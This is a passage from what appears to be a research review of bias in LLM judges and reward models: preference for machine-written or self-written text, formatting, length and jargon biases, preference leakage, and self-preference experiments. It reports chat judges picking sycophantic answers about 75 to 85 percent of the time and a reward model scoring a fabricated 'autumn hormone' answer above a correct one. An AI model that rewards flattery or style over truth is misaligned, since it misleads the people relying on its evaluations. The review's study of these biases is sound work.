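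A judge might still respond to signs of machine authorship without connecting them to the word "AI". Asvin G. and Lindsey found separate mechanisms that make this conceivable. But a judge that favors text with those signs, and disfavors the same text once it is labeled as AI, would behave just like a judge that likes the signs for their own sake, so assuming recognition would not improve the prediction.

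Because the text and the label have opposite effects, writers also have a reason to hide their use of AI. The judges in the second literary experiment chose machine-written passages least often when the labels were accurate.

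## Audits of preference data, reward models and assistant style

Under the learned-style and reward-model explanations, a preference can pass from raters to reward models and then to chat models. Most studies examine only one of these steps.

### What readers prefer

If readers like the edited prose of chat models, a judge that favors it may only be reflecting human taste. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, tested this with scientific writing. They had GPT-3.5 improve one passage from each of 3,000 natural language processing papers from 2022. They used instructions that colleagues and students said they often gave chatbots, such as to polish a text or improve its coherence. Twenty researchers in the field then compared the original and edited versions of 200 passages, with two raters for each pair.

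The table shows the average preference for the improved version. A value of 2 means every rater strongly preferred it, and 0 means raters had no preference overall.

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

All but the last are statistically significant. The effects are modest, and the design probably enlarged them. Miletić and Falk picked the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, and left out pairs with obvious signs of a model's work. Many of the instructions also asked for clarity.

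In interviews afterward, five raters were generally negative about model-assisted writing, although the ratings as a whole favored it. Similarly, people in the label experiments liked machine text more than the idea of it. The result also depends on the kind of text, since most human readers in Laurito and colleagues' experiment preferred the sellers' product descriptions to GPT-4's.

The raters studied in *Verbalized Sampling* tended to favor text to which a pretrained model assigned high probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this tendency, because the raters really do prefer such text.

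### Formatting and a few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, audited models' preferences for formatting, the most visible part of assistant style. They collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold text, removed the pattern, and had several models choose between the two versions. A model with no preference for the pattern would choose the original half the time. The table shows how often five of the models chose the original, as a percentage of 200 pairs for each pattern.

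| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic output verdicts in words, while the reward models ArmoRM and FsfairX output scores. The row for Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO, uses the reward implied by the model's likelihoods.

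Four of the five models strongly favored bold text, but their preferences for emojis and exclamation marks differed. A shared preference for model text would have to come from features that most models favor, which evidently excludes emojis and exclamation marks. Formatting is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The summaries in the résumé experiment were only about 50 words long, with little room for lists or headings, and most models still preferred the machine-written ones.

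Zhang and colleagues reported that human raters and GPT-4 both favored long answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emojis and links. The comparison is rough because the people and GPT-4 judged different collections of answers.

The audit also measured how much biased data a reward model needs to pick up a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 ranked pairs and removed every pair containing a given pattern. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the list always won (0.7% of the data) raised this to 77.5%. The same share of bold text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

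These planted pairs gave the reward model an unusually clear signal, since the two answers differed only in the pattern and the same side won every time. Ordinary rankings are noisier, so 500 ordinary pairs would probably have a smaller effect. But the experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong formatting preference from a part of its data that a developer could easily overlook.

This preference also affected what models wrote. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama 3 8B with DPO, all four resulting models used bold text and lists more often than the original, including the one whose reward model had learned only from the filtered data.

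### Five features in isolation

Bharadwaj and colleagues, who counted how often structure and jargon appear in training data, also tested how length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect reward models' scores. They used 100 questions for each feature.

GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to strengthen one feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The comparison used only the two rewrites, so any other effects of rewriting should appear in both. Four reward models and three chat models chose between the two, and three people judged each pair.

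On average, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across the five features, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choices.

Disagreement varied widely between features. People liked structure about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The chat models, acting as judges, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Some of the most recognizable parts of assistant style, such as numbered lists, therefore appeal to both people and these models.

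People saw no benefit when GPT-4o added jargon to answers, even though raters had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time in the training data. One possibility is that those raters were rewarding the expertise that often comes with technical terms, while the reward model learned to reward the terms themselves. GPT-4o would then have added the terms without the expertise. Another explanation, suggested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that raters notice a feature more when it is isolated.

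To test whether the training data caused these preferences, the researchers had GPT-4o add a feature such as jargon to answers that raters had rejected, then retrained the reward models with pairs containing the altered answers included. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The drop was 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models stayed about the same.

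Disagreement rose slightly for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored these features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Retraining with a different contrast between chosen and rejected answers can thus change what a reward model favors, much as changing the negatives did for search rankers.

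### Small leads and steady verdicts

A reward model that nearly always favors a feature may still give it only a small reward, because these percentages count every higher score equally, whatever the margin. For example, the raters' 54.4% preference for jargon implies a reward difference of 0.18 points. A reward model that learned exactly this difference would score the version with jargon higher every time if the two answers differed in nothing else, though raters would choose it only slightly more than half the time.

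Other differences between the answers make the result less extreme. If they change the difference in scores by random amounts with a standard deviation of σ, the version with jargon wins in this share of pairs:

share = Φ(0.18/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is 82% if σ is 0.2 and 64% if σ is 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to a chat model that always gives its more probable verdict. People's tastes differ, so their choices split, while a single model applies the same preference every time. This may partly explain why models chose GPT-4's paper abstracts more often than people did (78% versus 61%) in the experiment by Laurito and colleagues. It can't explain the gap on products, because most people preferred the human version there.

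*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a tiny difference in score decides which answer is chosen. Of two answers explaining why leaves change color, one is short and correct, and the other is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the usual formula, the false answer would win only 50.4% of the time, but a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer would keep the false one.

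Shinoda and colleagues also tested reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style. The better answer is the more stylish one in the easy part of the benchmark, while the worse answer is more stylish in the hard part. The table shows how often three reward models picked the better answer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX (7B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
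| INF (70B) | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

On the hard part, where the worse answer was the more stylish one, even the largest model did little better than guessing. Length seems to explain much of this. An existing method that subtracts the estimated effect of length from the reward raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard part to 80.1%, but lowered it on the easy part to 59.6%, because the corrected model preferred the less stylish answer.

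Some developers have already trained their reward models not to favor long answers, but this training can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers to school math problems. The correct answer was either concise, at about 171 words, or padded to about 477. An older model built on DeBERTa picked the concise correct answer 49.5% of the time and the padded one 83.7%. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI picked the concise one 81.2% of the time and the padded one 56.2%. Some vendors' training may therefore no longer reward length.

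All five models penalized hedging. Starting a correct answer with a statement that the writer was not entirely sure reduced how often the models picked it over a direct but wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. This would put human text at a disadvantage if people hedge more than chatbots do, but the experiment didn't compare human and chatbot text.

### Rewards for one model's style

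Fein and colleagues also asked whether a reward model favors the style of a particular language model. They used ten language models and 4,800 answers to real users' prompts, written by 24 models. For each answer and each of the ten models, they computed

relative fit = log-likelihood per byte under this model − median of the same figure under the other nine

A high relative fit means the answer is more typical of this model than of the others. They then correlated relative fit with each reward model's scores.

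| Reward model | Fit to Qwen2.5-7B | Fit to its own base model | Most negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | Gemma 2 9B, −0.12 |
| Skywork, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | Llama 2 7B, −0.21 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.06 | Llama 2 7B, −0.12 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | −0.05 | Qwen2.5 0.5B, −0.20 |
| OpenAssistant, based on DeBERTa | 0.18 | Not measured | Gemma 2 9B, −0.23 |

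The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance in reward ranks (the square of the correlation). The largest correlation in the table, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%. For individual language models, Fein and colleagues put the share at 4% to 16%.

All five reward models gave higher scores to text that fit Qwen2.5-7B, whatever model they were built on. For four of them, the base model's style was also measured, and none favored it as much as Qwen2.5-7B's. The one built on Qwen3 8B favored Llama 3.1's style (0.17) more than its own base's (0.06). These reward models therefore showed little sign of favoring their own base models' styles, though Fein and colleagues cite work by Malik and colleagues in which reward models ranked text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average.

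It is less clear that the reward models were responding to style. Text that Qwen2.5-7B predicts well may score higher because it is better. The calculation also pooled answers to different prompts, although training on rankings only teaches a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt. If Qwen2.5-7B predicts answers to some kinds of request especially well, and the reward models give those answers high scores, a correlation would appear even if the reward models had no preference for Qwen's style. Repeating the calculation within pairs of answers to the same prompt would remove this problem.

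The 1% figure also doesn't measure a general preference for machine text. Relative fit subtracts what the language models have in common, so it would not detect a preference that applied equally to all of them.

None of these audits reports how reward models score human-written answers against machine-written ones, which would be the most direct test of the reward-model explanation. There is only indirect evidence: Miletić and Falk found that GPT-3.5's edits added longer and more complex words, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models overvalue jargon. A reward model might therefore score the edited passages higher than the originals for their vocabulary. Testing this would require pairs of passages that state the same facts, along with human verdicts on the same pairs.

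### Why models from different vendors write alike

A learned style can produce a preference shared across vendors only if the vendors' models have learned similar styles. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models from different vendors edit text in similar ways. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and the feedback to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku.

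When asked for a general revision, all three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%.

The models' revisions also changed the draft's vocabulary more than the students' revisions did. On a scale from 0 for identical word frequencies to 1 for no shared words, the students' revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

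Abdulhai and colleagues also converted the essays into embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, in a common direction and into an area with no human essays. The plot is weaker evidence than the word counts, because the method picks out the dimensions along which the texts vary most, and all the essays were about one topic.

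The similarity extends beyond editing. Abdulhai and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that models from different providers gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) notes that each model has its own habits, such as the name Elara in stories by Google's Gemma and Elias in stories by some other models. A common style with small variations would fit a strong preference that models share, combined with a weaker preference for text from their own family.

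Different vendors' models may write alike because raters everywhere reward similar features, or because of their training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If several developers used the same data, their models could pick up the same habits even if raters had no preferences in common.

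The training stage at which writing becomes more uniform seems to vary. A study by Liu found that fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety and that DPO reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites later work in which some models lost the most variety during fine-tuning on examples. It also reports that some models' outputs varied more than the text they were supposed to match, so uniformity isn't inevitable.

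Developers can also spread a style by training one model on another's output. This leads to preference leakage, in which a judge favors models trained on text the judge generated. Li and colleagues described it in 2025 as a form of contamination in model-based evaluation. Because the judge did not write the text it favors, the effect is closer to same-family preference than to self-preference in the strict sense, with the family defined by training data instead of vendor. In the image-captioning study, for example, LLaVA-1.5 favored a model trained on data from a LLaVA model.

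Preference leakage could also help explain the shared preference. If many developers train on answers from the same few leading models, text from vendors across the market may contain features familiar to a judge. Both the perplexity and the learned-style explanations predict this.

### Judges before and after post-training

If post-training creates the preference, a judge that has only been through pretraining should not have it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the two kinds of judge for self-preference. They used several Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 500 requests from AlpacaEval, and took the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference:

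score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the reference picks it

The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points, and the post-trained version scored 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists before post-training and that post-training does not necessarily strengthen it.

A judge can score high without preferring its own answers. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are bad and the reference picks them in only 25% of pairs, the judge scores 25 points. This flaw matters most in this comparison because pretrained models tend to write worse answers and judge less reliably, so much of the 25.6 points could have arisen this way.

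The same flaw could explain why small models scored so high. Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points when its answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. Roytburg and colleagues, whose correction accounts for bad answers, found the opposite trend in the Qwen2.5 series on exam questions.

The results therefore do not show whether pretrained judges favor their own text. The entropy measurements described earlier suggested that models begin to process their own text differently during post-training, but those experiments involved no judging. The results also do not test whether judges prefer machine text to human text, because both answers in each pair came from models.

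Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations. Afterward, the Llama model scored 2.1 points and the Qwen model 1.1. The paper gives two sets of figures for the vendors' post-trained versions, 10.5 and 2.1 in one place and 6.1 and 7.6 in another. The first set may belong to the pretrained models. Each fine-tuned model scored lower than its counterpart in both sets.

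The learned-style and perplexity explanations also predict this result. Adding human-written answers would be a useful next step. If both models learned to prefer one style from their shared training, self-preference should fall while their preference for each other's text over human text rises.

### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting the answers tests whether the preference depends on their wording. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed that model from the reference judges. The table shows the self-preference scores the paper gives as examples.

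| Judge | Shared style | Before, points | After, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

Self-preference fell by about 30% to 60% in these cases, so wording seems to account for a good part of it, though the flaw in the score makes the exact share unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 may have improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them. The reference judges would then pick those answers more often, and an unreliable judge's score would fall even if its preferences stayed the same. This could explain much of the drop for the smaller pretrained Llama.

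The experiment also can't separate the main explanations. After the rewrite, neither answer was in the judge's own words, so the judge's answer lost its familiar style, its recognizable traces and probably some of its advantage in predictability at the same time. The remaining preference may come from the content. Chen and colleagues compared embeddings to check that the meaning had survived, but such checks can miss important changes. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when asked only to correct its grammar.

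In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested a much smaller change, which is easier to interpret. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their choices. Mahbub and Feng then replaced just two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The analysis covered cases in which the judge's answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. After the replacement, judges were less likely to claim the wrong answer as their own and less likely to prefer it.

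The effect of the swap depends on the relation between the judge and the text, rather than on a drop in quality. Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered answers to other judges, whose preferences changed much less, and human raters found the original and altered versions equal in quality.

Swapping two words barely changes an answer's structure, tone or polish, so a general preference for assistant style can't easily explain the drop. Mahbub and Feng attribute it to self-recognition, but they didn't measure how much of the drop perplexity could explain.

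Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the remaining differences in style by having each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer. Self-preference, which had fallen earlier, rose even though both answers were now in the judge's own words. Judges also became more likely to claim the wrong answer as their own. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, judges choose the one they agree with.

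This result is a problem for any explanation based only on wording, including perplexity. But the paraphrase may have weakened the competitor's argument, because the judge had to restate a case for a conclusion it had rejected. A fairer test would have a third model paraphrase the argument in the judge's style and a person check the result.

Mahbub and Feng also put style and agreement in conflict by pairing the judge's wrong choice with an explanation by the competitor, and the competitor's correct choice with an explanation by the judge. The three stronger models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout) became more likely to pick the correct choice when it came with their own explanation. The two weaker models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) became less accurate.

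So for the stronger models, their own wording could outweigh their earlier opinion. Another explanation is that a strong model may write a more convincing argument than its competitor, and a judge should respond to a better argument.

Roytburg and colleagues later applied their correction for uncertain judges to the same setup. Llama 4 Scout kept a self-preference of about 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the competitor. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had negative values, from −2.5 to −15.2. The two small models seem to have picked their own wrong answers mostly because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, so the effect of new wording on them may be weak evidence about self-preference.
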